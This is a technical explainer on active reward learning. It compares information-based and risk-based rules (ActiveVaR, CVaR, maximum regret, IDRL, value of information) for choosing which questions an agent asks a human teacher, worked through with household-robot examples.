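# Directing human feedback to the situations where an agent's uncertainty about values is riskiest

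## Why a machine that is unsure of its goal has to ask

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a language model, infers its goal from people's demonstrations or their answers to questions. Designers use it because they can rarely write down a goal without leaving something out. In active reward learning, the agent also chooses the questions.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives an example in which a person teaches a robot to set a table by placing a vase in the centre once. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup that happened to be there. The demonstration fits all three goals, and the robot will need to know which is right as soon as somebody rearranges the table.

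The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed designing machines around this kind of doubt. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) starts from his three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Such a machine has to learn what people prefer, and asking them is the most direct way.

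### Reward, policy and regret

A reward function, R, is a numerical statement of how good each situation or outcome is. For the vase it might give 4 points to the spot the person prefers and 0 to every other spot. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, or "state". The value of a policy is the reward it collects on average over time, with later rewards counting for less:

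V(π, R) = expected sum, over steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, of γᵗ × (reward at step t)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a point that arrives after three steps counts as 0.73 of a point now.

Regret is the value that the agent's policy loses against the best policy under the true reward function:

regret(π, R) = V(best policy for R, R) − V(π, R)

Brown and colleagues call the same quantity policy loss. It is never negative, and it depends on the agent's starting state. Suppose the person wants the vase above the cup, while the robot's best guess is "in the centre". The robot's regret is zero as long as the spot above the cup is the centre. If someone moves the cup to a corner, the regret becomes 4, even though the robot's error about the person is the same.

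### How the agent learns from an answer

Since the agent does not know R, it keeps a probability distribution over the candidate reward functions. To update that distribution it needs a model of the teacher, meaning whoever answers its questions. Teachers slip, so the usual model has them choose better options more often without always choosing the best one. Researchers call such a teacher Boltzmann-rational. In state s, the teacher takes action a with probability

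P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), summing over all available actions b

Here Q(s, a) is the value, under R, of taking action a and then acting as well as possible, and β is the teacher's reliability. At β = 0 the teacher acts at random, and as β grows the teacher comes closer to always picking the best action.

If a table has ten possible spots and β = 1, a teacher who gives the centre 4 points and every other spot 0 will put the vase in the centre with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + 9), or about 0.86. A teacher who does not care where it goes will put it there with probability 0.10.

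The agent combines these probabilities with its earlier belief by Bayes' rule:

P(R | answers) ∝ P(answers | R) × P(R)

The result is the reward posterior. Suppose the robot begins with equal belief in "centre", "above the cup" and "anywhere", at a table where the spot above the cup is also the centre. One demonstration moves the three hypotheses to about 47, 47 and 6 percent. More demonstrations at the same table would all but eliminate "anywhere" but would never separate the other two. If the robot instead asks for a second demonstration with the cup in a corner, and the teacher puts the vase above the cup, belief in "above the cup" rises to 97 percent. Real reward functions have too many parameters to calculate the posterior exactly, so programs approximate it, often by drawing a large sample of plausible reward functions from it.

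When the teacher compares two behaviours, A and B, the standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If A is worth one point more than B, the teacher prefers A 73 percent of the time. A gap of three points raises that to 95 percent, and with no gap it is 50 percent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the reward scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that adding the same amount to every reward leaves all the predicted answers unchanged, so an agent can't learn the absolute level of the rewards from comparisons.

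Both formulas are cases of a more general one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as an approximately rational choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown, while in a demonstration they are implicitly everything the person could have done. Switching a robot off is also a choice, because the person could have let it continue, so it is evidence that whatever the robot was about to do has a low reward.

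Under the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate falls to zero as the gap widens, but real people still make occasional careless mistakes. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the teacher answers at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the predicted agreement at a gap of five points from 99 to 94 percent. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows, by theory and experiment, that overestimating β is particularly harmful, because an agent that overestimates its teacher's reliability mistakes slips for preferences.

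### What the agent can ask for

A query is one question to a teacher. Five kinds are common.

| Query | What the teacher does |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task from a starting point that the agent chooses |
| Action label | Names the right action in a single state, for example "move left" at one moment of a drive |
| Critique | Watches the agent's behaviour and marks which stretches are good and which are bad |
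| Comparison | Picks the better of two behaviours, or of two written answers |
| Numerical rating | Scores one behaviour, for example from 1 to 10 |

A demonstration generally carries more information than a comparison, but the teacher must be able to perform the behaviour. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, note that people struggle to demonstrate the motion of an arm with many joints or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and to put a number on how good an action is. Comparisons and critiques require only that the teacher recognise good behaviour. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, attribute the popularity of comparisons to an assumption that people find them easier than absolute scores. How easily a person can label actions depends largely on the task. Bajgar and colleagues observe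 that driving for a while in a simulator is more natural for a person than labelling a pile of unrelated snapshots.

### Doubt that answers can remove

An agent may be unable to predict a teacher's answer because it does not yet know the reward function. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more answers reduce it. The answer may also be unpredictable because the teacher is inconsistent. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and it would remain even if the agent knew the reward function perfectly. For the Bradley-Terry model, *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that track their own uncertainty, attributes all the randomness to the preference label and treats the reward as a fixed quantity that the agent does not know.

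An agent will waste questions if it chooses those whose answers it can't predict without considering whether the person can answer them reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely at the start. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would split the range in half, and the robot can't predict the answer. But the person can hardly tell the two speeds apart, so the reply will be close to noise.

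Even perfect answers leave some ambiguity about the goal. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many reward functions can produce the same policy. In a state with only one available action, every reward function leads to that action, so no action label from that state can distinguish between them. The agent doesn't need to distinguish between them to act there, but the ambiguity may matter later if it applies what it learned in surroundings where those reward functions lead to different actions.

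### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a coin that lands heads with probability p it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. Information gain is the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce the entropy of a chosen quantity.

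Suppose the robot is split evenly between "centre" and "above the cup", which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and asks a question that separates the two. A teacher who never errs removes the whole bit. A teacher who errs one time in ten leaves the robot 90 percent sure, with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the robot gains 0.53 bits. The robot gains nothing from a teacher who answers at random.

The same number comes out of a second calculation, which Bıyık and colleagues use to explain why information gain tends to favour easy questions:

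information gain = (agent's uncertainty about the answer) − (teacher's own expected uncertainty when answering)

For the teacher who errs one time in ten, the gain is 1 − 0.47, again 0.53 bits. For the plate question, both terms are close to 1, so the gain is close to 0.

An agent can compute how much an answer would reduce its uncertainty about the reward function, the best action, or its own regret, and it may ask different questions depending on which it uses.

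### Why answers are scarce

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) stress in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* that a two-way comparison yields at most 1 bit of information. Singling out one of a thousand equally likely reward functions therefore takes about ten perfect answers, and noisy answers carry less information. They add that the agent typically needs tens of thousands of comparisons when the reward model is a neural network.

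Human time limits how much feedback an agent can get. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues compared video clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds over an average query, so an experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human work. It took so little time only because people judged less than 1 percent of what the agent did. A reinforcement-learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to watch in full. Long written answers take longer to judge than short clips, and hard questions add to the work.

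Collecting more ordinary data does not solve the problem. Bajgar and colleagues note that many of the risky situations where an agent most needs to be reliable may be rare in naturally occurring demonstrations. A thousand hours of uneventful driving contain little about what to do when a child runs into the road, so the agent or its designers would have to ask about such cases on purpose.

### From robots to language models

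The field grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, a method Russell introduced in 1998 for recovering a reward function from demonstrations. In 2009 Lopes and colleagues made it active by having the agent ask for the right action in states where its posterior left the policy most uncertain. By 2017 Sadigh and colleagues had a system that generated its own pairs of driving trajectories for people to compare, and had tested it in simulation and with human users. In the same year Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks on comparisons to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They sent people the pairs on which several reward predictors disagreed most, found that this sometimes made results worse, and suggested that later work choose pairs by the expected value of the information instead. Brown and colleagues then proposed asking about states where the learned policy risked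 a large loss. Meanwhile, comparisons became a standard way of training language models. In the pipeline that Liu and colleagues describe, developers train the model on answers written by people, fit a reward model to human comparisons of its outputs, and then adjust the language model to score well on that reward model. Some newer methods skip the reward model and learn from the comparisons directly. Either way, developers have a limited budget for human labels and must decide which outputs to show to whom.

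### Most unsure, or most at stake

An agent that can get only a limited number of answers could ask where it is most unsure or where a mistake would do the most harm. These are often the same situations, because learning the reward function usually improves the policy, but they can differ. Bajgar and colleagues observe that once the agent knows one action is better than another in some state, learning how much better won't improve its choice between them, even if it is still very unsure of the difference. Similarly, someone fitting a walking exoskeleton to its user wants the most comfortable gait and doesn't need an exact ranking of the uncomfortable ones.

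Suppose an agent can ask a perfectly reliable teacher about one of two situations. In the first, the agent is split 50 to 50 between two actions, and the wrong one loses 1 point. In the second, it is 90 percent sure which action is right, but the wrong one loses 100 points. An answer provides 1 bit of information in the first situation and 0.47 bits in the second. It prevents an average loss of 0.5 points in the first and 10 points in the second. To minimize its expected loss, the agent should ask about the second situation, even though it would gain more information by asking about the first.

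If the second situation arises less than a twentieth as often as the first, asking about the first prevents more harm over time, even though the stakes are lower. A designer who cares mainly about the worst case may still prefer to ask about the second. In some projects, such as a study of what motivates mice in a maze, the aim is to find the reward function itself, and asking for information is plainly right. For an agent that has to act, the choice depends on how well it can estimate the harm its mistakes would do, using the same uncertain beliefs that made it ask.

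## Scoring a question by information or by risk

To choose between questions, an agent needs a query rule, or acquisition function, which is a formula that scores every question it could ask. The agent then asks the teacher the question with the best score. The rules below all use a sample of M reward functions R₁, …, R_M from the reward posterior, in which more plausible reward functions appear more often. They differ in what the agent calculates from the sample.

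Suppose a household robot has two jobs and time to ask a perfectly reliable teacher one question. The first job is to fetch a snack from one of three shelves, which are equally likely to be the right one. A wrong choice loses 1 point. The second is to decide whether to pour away an unlabelled bottle. Pouring it away gains 1 point if doing so is harmless and loses 100 points if it is harmful, and the robot puts the chance of harm at 0.9 percent. The expected value of pouring is 0.991 × 1 − 0.009 × 100 = 0.091, slightly more than the 0 points for leaving the bottle alone, so without advice the robot pours.

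### Rules that count information

The most common information rule scores a question q by its information gain about the reward function:

gain(q) = H(R) − expected H(R, given the answer to q)

Here H is entropy. Calculated directly, this would take a new posterior for every possible answer to every possible question. Bıyık and colleagues get by with the existing sample. Let pᵢ(a) be the probability that a teacher with reward function Rᵢ gives answer a, and let p̄(a) be the average of pᵢ(a) over the sample. Then

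gain(q) ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log₂( pᵢ(a) / p̄(a) )

A question scores highly when the sampled reward functions confidently predict conflicting answers. For the snack, each hypothesis predicts a different shelf with probability 1, and the average probability for each shelf is 1/3, so asking would gain log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Asking about the bottle would gain only 0.074 bits because the robot is already 99.1 percent sure about it.

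The same calculation works when the answer is a whole demonstration. For each sampled reward function, Bajgar and colleagues simulate what the teacher might do from a given starting point, then compare how probable that behaviour is under that reward function with how probable it is under the sample as a whole.

Finding the best sequence of questions in advance is computationally intractable, so in practice the agent picks one question at a time. Bıyık and colleagues also show when it should stop. They score each question by its information gain minus a penalty, such as for the time it takes to answer, and prove that the agent should stop exactly when the best remaining question has a negative score. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the household robot would ask about the snack and never about the bottle.

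Lopes and colleagues chose a different target, the teacher's action. For each state s and action a, their agent works out how probable the action would be under each sampled reward function and sorts these probabilities into K equal bins between 0 and 1. If μₛₐ(k) is the share of the sample that lands in bin k, the score of the state is the entropy of this histogram, averaged over the available actions A:

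score(s) = −(1/|A|) Σₐ Σₖ μₛₐ(k) log μₛₐ(k)

The agent asks which action is right in the state with the highest score. When every sampled reward function gives an action about the same probability, those probabilities all fall into one bin and the entropy is 0, no matter how much the reward functions differ elsewhere.

Kweon and colleagues proposed a similar rule in 2023 that averages the predictions first and then takes the entropy of the average. The difference matters in a state with two equally good actions, where every sampled reward function predicts a 50-50 choice. The histogram then has an entropy of 0, while the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. Bajgar and colleagues point out that a question in such a state teaches the agent nothing.

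None of these formulas includes the 100 points at stake in the bottle. Stakes can still affect the score indirectly, because a Boltzmann-rational teacher makes fewer mistakes when two options differ greatly in value, which makes the answer more informative. This effect disappears if the teacher is perfectly reliable.

### Rules that measure harm

Risk-directed rules start from what the agent would do if nobody answered. From a given starting state, its current policy has some regret, possibly zero, under each sampled reward function. A sample of 1,000 reward functions therefore gives 1,000 possible regrets, which the agent can condense into a single score in several ways:

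- Expected regret is their average.
- Value at risk (VaR) at level 0.95 is the 950th regret, counting up from the smallest.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.95 is the average of the 50 largest.
- Maximum regret is the largest.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) defines VaR at level α as the smallest number z such that the regret is at most z with probability at least α. Both VaR and CVaR come from finance, where CVaR is also called mean excess loss, mean shortfall or tail VaR (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999).

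For the bottle, about 991 of the 1,000 regrets are 0 and nine are 100. The average is 0.9 and the 950th smallest is 0. The 50 largest are nine 100s and 41 zeros, which average 18. For the snack, about a third of the regrets are 0 and the rest are 1.

| Score | Snack | Bottle | The robot asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 1.585 | 0.074 | Snack |
| Expected regret | 0.67 | 0.9 | Bottle |
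| VaR at 0.95 | 1 | 0 | Snack |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 1 | 18 | Bottle |
| Maximum regret | 1 | 100 | Bottle |

Although VaR measures risk, here it leads to the same question as information gain. VaR at level 0.95 marks where the worst 5 percent of cases begin and is unaffected by anything beyond that point, including a catastrophe with a probability of 0.9 percent. Raising the level to 0.99 would not help, because the robot is 99.1 percent sure that pouring is harmless. Above 0.991, the score jumps from 0 to 100.

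CVaR averages over the cases that VaR leaves out, so both the size of a rare loss and its probability count. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, list measuring dangers beyond VaR among CVaR's advantages. Raising α moves CVaR from expected regret, at α = 0, towards maximum regret as α approaches 1.

Maximum regret doesn't account for probability, so the bottle would score 100 even if the chance of harm were one in a billion. Brown and Niekum object to absolute worst cases because these tend to depend on reward functions that the demonstrations have already made very unlikely, which makes the resulting bounds too loose to be useful.

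None of the four scores accounts for reward functions that are missing from the sample. A sample of 100 has a 40 percent chance of containing no reward function under which pouring is harmful, in which case expected regret, VaR, CVaR and maximum regret are all 0 for the bottle. With a sample of 1,000, the chance is about one in 8,000. To find rare disasters, an agent therefore needs a large sample or a sampling method that targets them.

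### ActiveVaR step by step

Brown and colleagues turned VaR into a complete procedure, ActiveVaR, for a robot that has seen a few demonstrations and can ask for the right action in any state it chooses:

1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior, given the demonstrations so far.
2. Find the most probable reward function and compute the best policy for it.
3. For each state, calculate the regret of that policy under every sampled reward function, sort the regrets and read off the VaR.
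4. Ask the teacher for the right action in the state with the highest VaR.
5. Add the answer to the demonstrations, draw a new sample and recompute the policy.
6. Stop if the highest VaR in any state is now below a threshold ε. Otherwise return to step 3.

Step 3 takes little computation, because sampling the posterior already produces most of the values it needs. In a second version, the robot acts out its policy from the riskiest state and asks for a critique.

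In the table-setting task, a query is an arrangement of objects. The robot generates 50 random arrangements. For each one, it finds the best place for the vase under its most probable reward function and measures the distance from there to the best place under each sampled reward function. It then asks for a demonstration in the arrangement where the 95th percentile of these distances is largest. If the robot is unsure whether the vase should go "in the centre" or "above the cup", this arrangement would tend to have the cup far from the centre.

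Brown and colleagues compare ActiveVaR with the entropy rule of Lopes and colleagues on a small grid of coloured squares whose rewards the robot has to learn. Both rules lead to the same first question. Under the entropy rule, the robot next asks about another square beside a blue one, where it is still unsure what the teacher would do. But every route from that side of the grid crosses blue, so an answer about blue could not improve the route. Under ActiveVaR, the robot instead asks about a square next to a yellow one.

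The 950th of 1,000 sampled regrets is only an estimate of the VaR, and an unlucky sample could make it too low. Brown and Niekum correct for this by using a higher regret from the sorted list. For 95 percent confidence that the estimate is not too low, their formula takes the 961st.

The threshold ε is hard to choose because regret depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but doubles the regret, so a limit of "2 points" has no meaning until someone fixes the scale. Brown and Niekum fix it by requiring the absolute values of the reward weights to add up to 1. Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the regret by the value of the best policy, which turns it into a percentage. Adding a constant to every reward can still change that percentage without changing anyone's preferences. For example, if the constant raises the best policy's value from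 100 to 200, a regret of 5 falls from 5 percent of that value to 2.5 percent.

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by comparing the robot with a policy that acts at random:

normalised regret = (V(best) − V(robot)) / (V(best) − V(random))

A score of 0 means the robot is as good as possible, and 1 means it is no better than random. The robot has enough demonstrations once the VaR of this score is at most ε. With ε = 0.1 and a VaR level of 0.95, it needs no more demonstrations when it is 95 percent sure of achieving at least nine tenths of the possible improvement over random behaviour.

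Such a guarantee does not limit regret in the remaining 5 percent of cases. Under ActiveVaR, the household robot would ask about the snack, find that the VaR of both jobs was now 0, stop asking, and pour the bottle away. The guarantee would hold, since the robot would be more than 95 percent sure of having no regret, but the robot would still have a 0.9 percent chance of losing 100 points.

The choice of policy in step 2 adds to the problem. The most probable hypothesis is that pouring is harmless, so the best policy for that hypothesis is to pour, and the VaR stays at 0 even if the possible loss is a million points. A robot that maximised expected value over all the hypotheses would not pour if the possible loss exceeded about 110 points, and its regret would then be at most the 1 point it gave up. How risky a situation looks therefore depends on how cautious the robot's policy already is.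 *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) instead uses CVaR at this stage to find a policy that balances average performance against the worst cases, which makes the policy safer without putting any questions to a human.

### Comparing two behaviours with maximum regret

ActiveVaR selects a state to ask about, but an agent that learns from comparisons has to select two behaviours to show. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) chooses them by how much harm it would do to confuse one with the other.

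An agent can be very wrong about the reward function and still behave well. In a simulated driving task, researchers drew 3,000 random sets of weights for features such as speed and distance from another car. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, because many different weights led to much the same driving. An agent that reduces its uncertainty about the weights may therefore learn nothing that affects its decisions.

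Wilde and colleagues describe the user's preferences by costs, where lower is better, and define regret as a ratio. If P is the best path for weights w_P, and Q is the best path for weights w_Q, then

r(P, w_Q) = (cost of P under w_Q) / (cost of Q under w_Q)

A ratio of 1 means that taking P loses nothing even if w_Q is the truth, and 1.5 means that P costs half as much again as it should. The procedure is:

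1. Draw a set of possible weights and compute the best path for each.
2. For each pair of weights, add the two regrets: P's if w_Q is true, and Q's if w_P is true.
3. Multiply the sum by the posterior probabilities of both sets of weights.
4. Show the teacher the two paths with the highest result, and update the probabilities after the answer.
5. After a fixed number of questions, return the best path for the average weights.

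In symbols, the score of a pair is

score(P, Q) = P(w_P) × P(w_Q) × [ r(P, w_Q) + r(Q, w_P) ]

Multiplying by the probabilities answers the objection to absolute worst cases, because a pair scores highly only if both sets of weights are still plausible. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal et al., 2024) restates the rule with differences in reward instead of cost ratios, which makes it easy to apply to the household robot. For the bottle, the two regrets are 100 (pouring when it is harmful) and 1 (leaving it when pouring is harmless), so the score is 0.991 × 0.009 × 101 = 0.90. For two of the shelves, the score is 1/3 × 1/3 × 2 = 0.22, so the robot asks about the bottle. If the chance of harm fell below about 0.22 percent, it would ask about the snack instead. Unlike VaR, this rule has no fixed cut-off, but it still gives a low score to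 a sufficiently rare disaster.

The agent also has to know the best behaviour for each set of weights before it can compare them. Ellis and colleagues see this as the rule's main practical problem, because finding the best behaviour for even one reward function can be slow when the task is complicated. In their driving experiments, Wilde and colleagues prepared 200 sets of weights with the best path for each, which gave 40,000 possible pairs.

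### Information about the difference that matters

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) keeps information gain as the measure but narrows what the information is about. In its example, a robot collects food for a person in a small grid that contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. The robot can take only four steps, walls block some routes, and more food is always better. It doesn't know what the person likes, but can ask for a rating of any food.

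To learn the whole reward function, the robot would need four ratings. But only two routes could turn out to be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the choice between them comes down to the other two foods:

return(route 1) − return(route 2) = (cherry + apple) − (cherry + corn) = apple − corn

Suppose the robot's beliefs about the four ratings are independent and each has a variance of 1. The difference between the routes then has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the cherry or the pear doesn't change that variance, but exact ratings of the apple and the corn each reduce it by 1, so two queries are enough to bring it to 0.

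The general rule, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), has two steps. Write G(π) for the return that the agent expects from policy π, which is uncertain because the rewards are. The agent first finds the two policies whose difference in return it is least sure about, and then the question that would tell it most about that difference:

(π₁, π₂) = the pair of candidate policies with the largest H( G(π) − G(π′) )

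q = the question with the largest information gain about G(π₁) − G(π₂)

The agent generates the candidate policies by Thompson sampling, which means it repeatedly draws a reward function from the posterior and computes a good policy for it. If the agent's beliefs about the rewards are Gaussian, choosing a pair of candidates and choosing a question both reduce to comparing variances. The agent picks the pair whose difference has the largest variance, then the question that would leave that variance smallest.

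Lindner and colleagues give two reasons for not targeting the identity of the best policy, though it is a more obvious target. Keeping a probability for every possible policy is generally intractable, and the agent would waste questions working out which of two nearly equal policies was slightly better.

IDRL falls between the two families of rules, and which one it is closer to depends on how the agent measures uncertainty. For the household robot, the return of two policies that differ only in what they do with the bottle differs by either +1 or −100, with a variance of about 91. For two policies that differ only in the shelf, the variance is 0.67. The robot therefore asks about the bottle if it uses variances, but it would ask about the snack if it used exact entropies, because the entropy of a few separate possibilities depends on their probabilities and not on how far apart they are.

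The agent can also miss a rare harm when it draws its candidates. Only 0.9 percent of draws produce a policy that leaves the bottle alone, so three candidates would include one 2.7 percent of the time. Otherwise all three pour, and the comparison doesn't cover whether to leave the bottle alone.

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that they designed IDRL to find a good policy in a single environment. If somebody later moved the walls so that the robot could reach the pear, the robot would have no information about the pear. Asking about a narrower decision teaches the agent less that it can use in other decisions.

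### From a risky situation to a useful question

A high regret score identifies a situation in which the agent may do badly, but asking about that situation may not help. Bajgar and colleagues point out that the regret ActiveVaR assigns to a starting state may come from a choice the agent makes much later. If a delivery robot doesn't know which way to turn at a junction, its regret is high from every starting point that leads there, but asking a teacher for the right first step from the loading bay won't tell it which way to turn at the junction. Brown and colleagues themselves describe asking in the state with the highest VaR as an approximation to their aim of reducing the worst-case error with as few questions as possible.

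A more direct approach is to score each question by how far its answer would lower the risk. If the measure of risk is expected regret, this gives a familiar quantity. Suppose the agent always follows the policy with the highest expected value given what it knows. Before it asks, its expected regret is

E[ V(best policy for R, R) ] − max over π of E[ V(π, R) ]

After the answer it can choose again, so its expected regret, averaged over the possible answers, becomes

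E[ V(best policy for R, R) ] − E over answers of ( max over π of E[ V(π, R) | answer ] )

The first term is the same in both lines, because averaging over the answers gives back the agent's original beliefs. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

E over answers of ( max over π of E[ V(π, R) | answer ] ) − max over π of E[ V(π, R) ]

The value of information, a classical concept from decision theory, is how much better the agent expects to do if it hears the answer to a question before it acts. The question with the highest value of information is always the one that lowers expected regret most.

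A perfect answer removes all the regret, so for the household robot the value of information equals the expected regret in the table. If the robot could ask about the bottle first, it would pour only when that was harmless and earn 0.991 points on average, compared with 0.091 without asking. Asking about the bottle is therefore worth 0.9 points, and asking about the snack is worth 0.67.

The two scores diverge when the teacher makes mistakes. Suppose the teacher answers wrongly one time in ten. After hearing "harmful", the robot puts the chance of harm at only 7.6 percent, but that is enough for it to leave the bottle alone. After hearing "harmless", it pours. Its average regret falls from 0.9 to 0.19, so the question about the bottle is worth 0.71. The question about the snack is now worth 0.57, so the bottle question still ranks first.

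The value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer, but a question can raise the expected VaR. With the same unreliable teacher, the VaR for the bottle is 0 before the question. An answer of "harmful" raises it to 1, because the robot then leaves the bottle and probably gives up a point unnecessarily. On average, asking raises the VaR from 0 to 0.11, even though it makes the robot better off. An agent that chose questions by the expected drop in VaR would therefore avoid this question.

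The drawback is the amount of computation, because for each possible answer to each possible question, the agent has to reweight its sample, giving each reward function a weight of pᵢ(a), and find the best policy again. In 2011, Cohn, Durfee and Singh proposed a rule of this type that scores a question by the expected gain in the value of the agent's policy. Brown and colleagues consider it too slow for a robot that has to ask questions in real time, which is one reason they settled for finding where the VaR is highest.

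Ellis and colleagues offer a template that avoids some of this work. The designer supplies a function f(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) that measures how well two reward functions agree in the respect that matters, for example whether they rank behaviours in the same order. The agent then asks the question after which two reward functions drawn from its posterior would agree best on average:

score(q) = Σₐ [ average over i and j of pᵢ(a) pⱼ(a) f(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) ] / p̄(a)

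The agent can calculate this score from the sample it already has, without drawing a new one for each answer. The designer can also measure agreement on the situations where the agent will work, even if the questions come from somewhere else, such as a simulator. If f is minus the regret from acting on one reward function when the other is true, the score comes close to the value of information. However, the score assumes that the agent acts on a random draw from its posterior, while the classical formula assumes that it makes the best use of everything it knows.

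### The teacher's own attitude to risk

In all the rules so far, the risk is that the agent has misunderstood the teacher. Work on "risk-sensitive" reward learning often deals instead with how the teacher feels about gambles. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) begins with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and another holds 50 of each. Offered 100 dollars for drawing a red ball, most people choose the second urn, as if they thought the first had fewer red balls. They also choose the second urn when offered the same amount for a black ball, so no single estimate of the first urn's contents explains both choices.

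Chen and colleagues therefore model a teacher who considers a set of probability distributions, called a risk envelope, and acts to limit the expected cost under the worst of them. CVaR has the same mathematical form. At level 0.95, the set contains every distribution that makes each outcome at most 20 times as likely as it was originally. For the bottle, the worst of these raises the chance of harm from 0.9 to 18 percent, and 18 percent of 100 points gives the 18 in the table.

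Their agent tries to learn the shape of the teacher's envelope by influencing events, as a robot can when a person has to react to its movements. It predicts which event would produce a reaction least like those it has already seen, and makes that event more likely. Although the subject is risk, this method chooses questions for the new information they would provide and does not account for the harm from a wrong guess.

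The two kinds of risk can still interfere with each other. A teacher who tells the household robot to leave the bottle alone may know that pouring it would be harmful, or may not know and dislike a 0.9 percent chance of disaster. A robot that considers only the first explanation will conclude that pouring is harmful, and that mistake will affect every regret it calculates afterwards.

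## Where the scoring rules fail and what has been proved about a repair

Most of these rules are shortcuts that can lead an agent to ask a useless question. Bajgar and colleagues built small examples in which three of them do so: the policy-entropy rule of Lopes and colleagues, the action-entropy rule of Kweon and colleagues, and ActiveVaR. They then proposed a replacement, PAC-EIG, and proved that an agent using it eventually learns a reliable policy even if its teacher makes mistakes. Earlier proofs for this kind of learning assumed a perfect teacher, who only has to show the right action once in each state.

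### Asking where the best action is already known

Under the policy-entropy rule, the agent asks in the state where it is least sure how often the teacher would take each action. The counterexample has two states with two actions each and a teacher with β = 2.

| State | First action is worth | Second action is worth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 (90 percent likely) or 2 | 3 (90 percent likely) or 2 |
| B | 5 or 7, equally likely | 1 |

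The agent should ask in A, where there is an 18 percent chance that one action is better than the other and the agent doesn't know which. In B the first action is certainly the best, so no answer it got there could change what it does.

The rule nevertheless gives B the higher score, 1.0 bit against 0.860 for A. In B, the teacher takes the first action 99.97 percent of the time if it is worth 5 and 99.9994 percent of the time if it is worth 7. These two cases are equally likely, which gives 1 bit. In A, the teacher is indifferent with probability 0.82 and favours each action with probability 0.09, which gives 0.860 bits.

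These scores treat 99.97 and 99.9994 percent as entirely different predictions. Lopes and colleagues' published formula instead sorts the probabilities into bins. With ten bins, as in Bajgar and colleagues' experiments, both probabilities fall in the top bin, so B scores 0 and the agent correctly asks in A. But the failure returns with a less reliable teacher. At β = 0.2, the two probabilities in B are 69 and 77 percent, which fall in separate bins, so B scores 1 bit again while A scores only 0.44.

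Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, calculate how many extra labels a similar mistake requires when people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Many methods choose the pair whose reward gap the agent knows least precisely, even if the agent is already sure that the gap is positive. Zhao and Jun's rule skips pairs whose winner is already clear. In their example, d unrelated comparisons all have a gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap g. The usual method needs on the order of d/g² labels, and theirs needs on the order of d + 1/g². With 100 comparisons and a small gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

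They aim to predict the winner of every pair, so about half of those 200 labels go to the near tie alone. An agent that only has to choose well can leave a near tie unresolved, because picking the wrong answer there loses a tenth of a point. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) makes the more general point that even when an agent seeks information about the decision itself, settling an improbable tie can yield a lot of information while barely improving the decision.

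### Asking the same question forever

Under the action-entropy rule, the agent averages its predictions of what the teacher would do and asks the teacher about the state where that average is most spread out. In the counterexample, the agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal square, and it doesn't know the penalties for the mud, water and lava squares along the way. One corner of the grid is a jail that nobody can leave.

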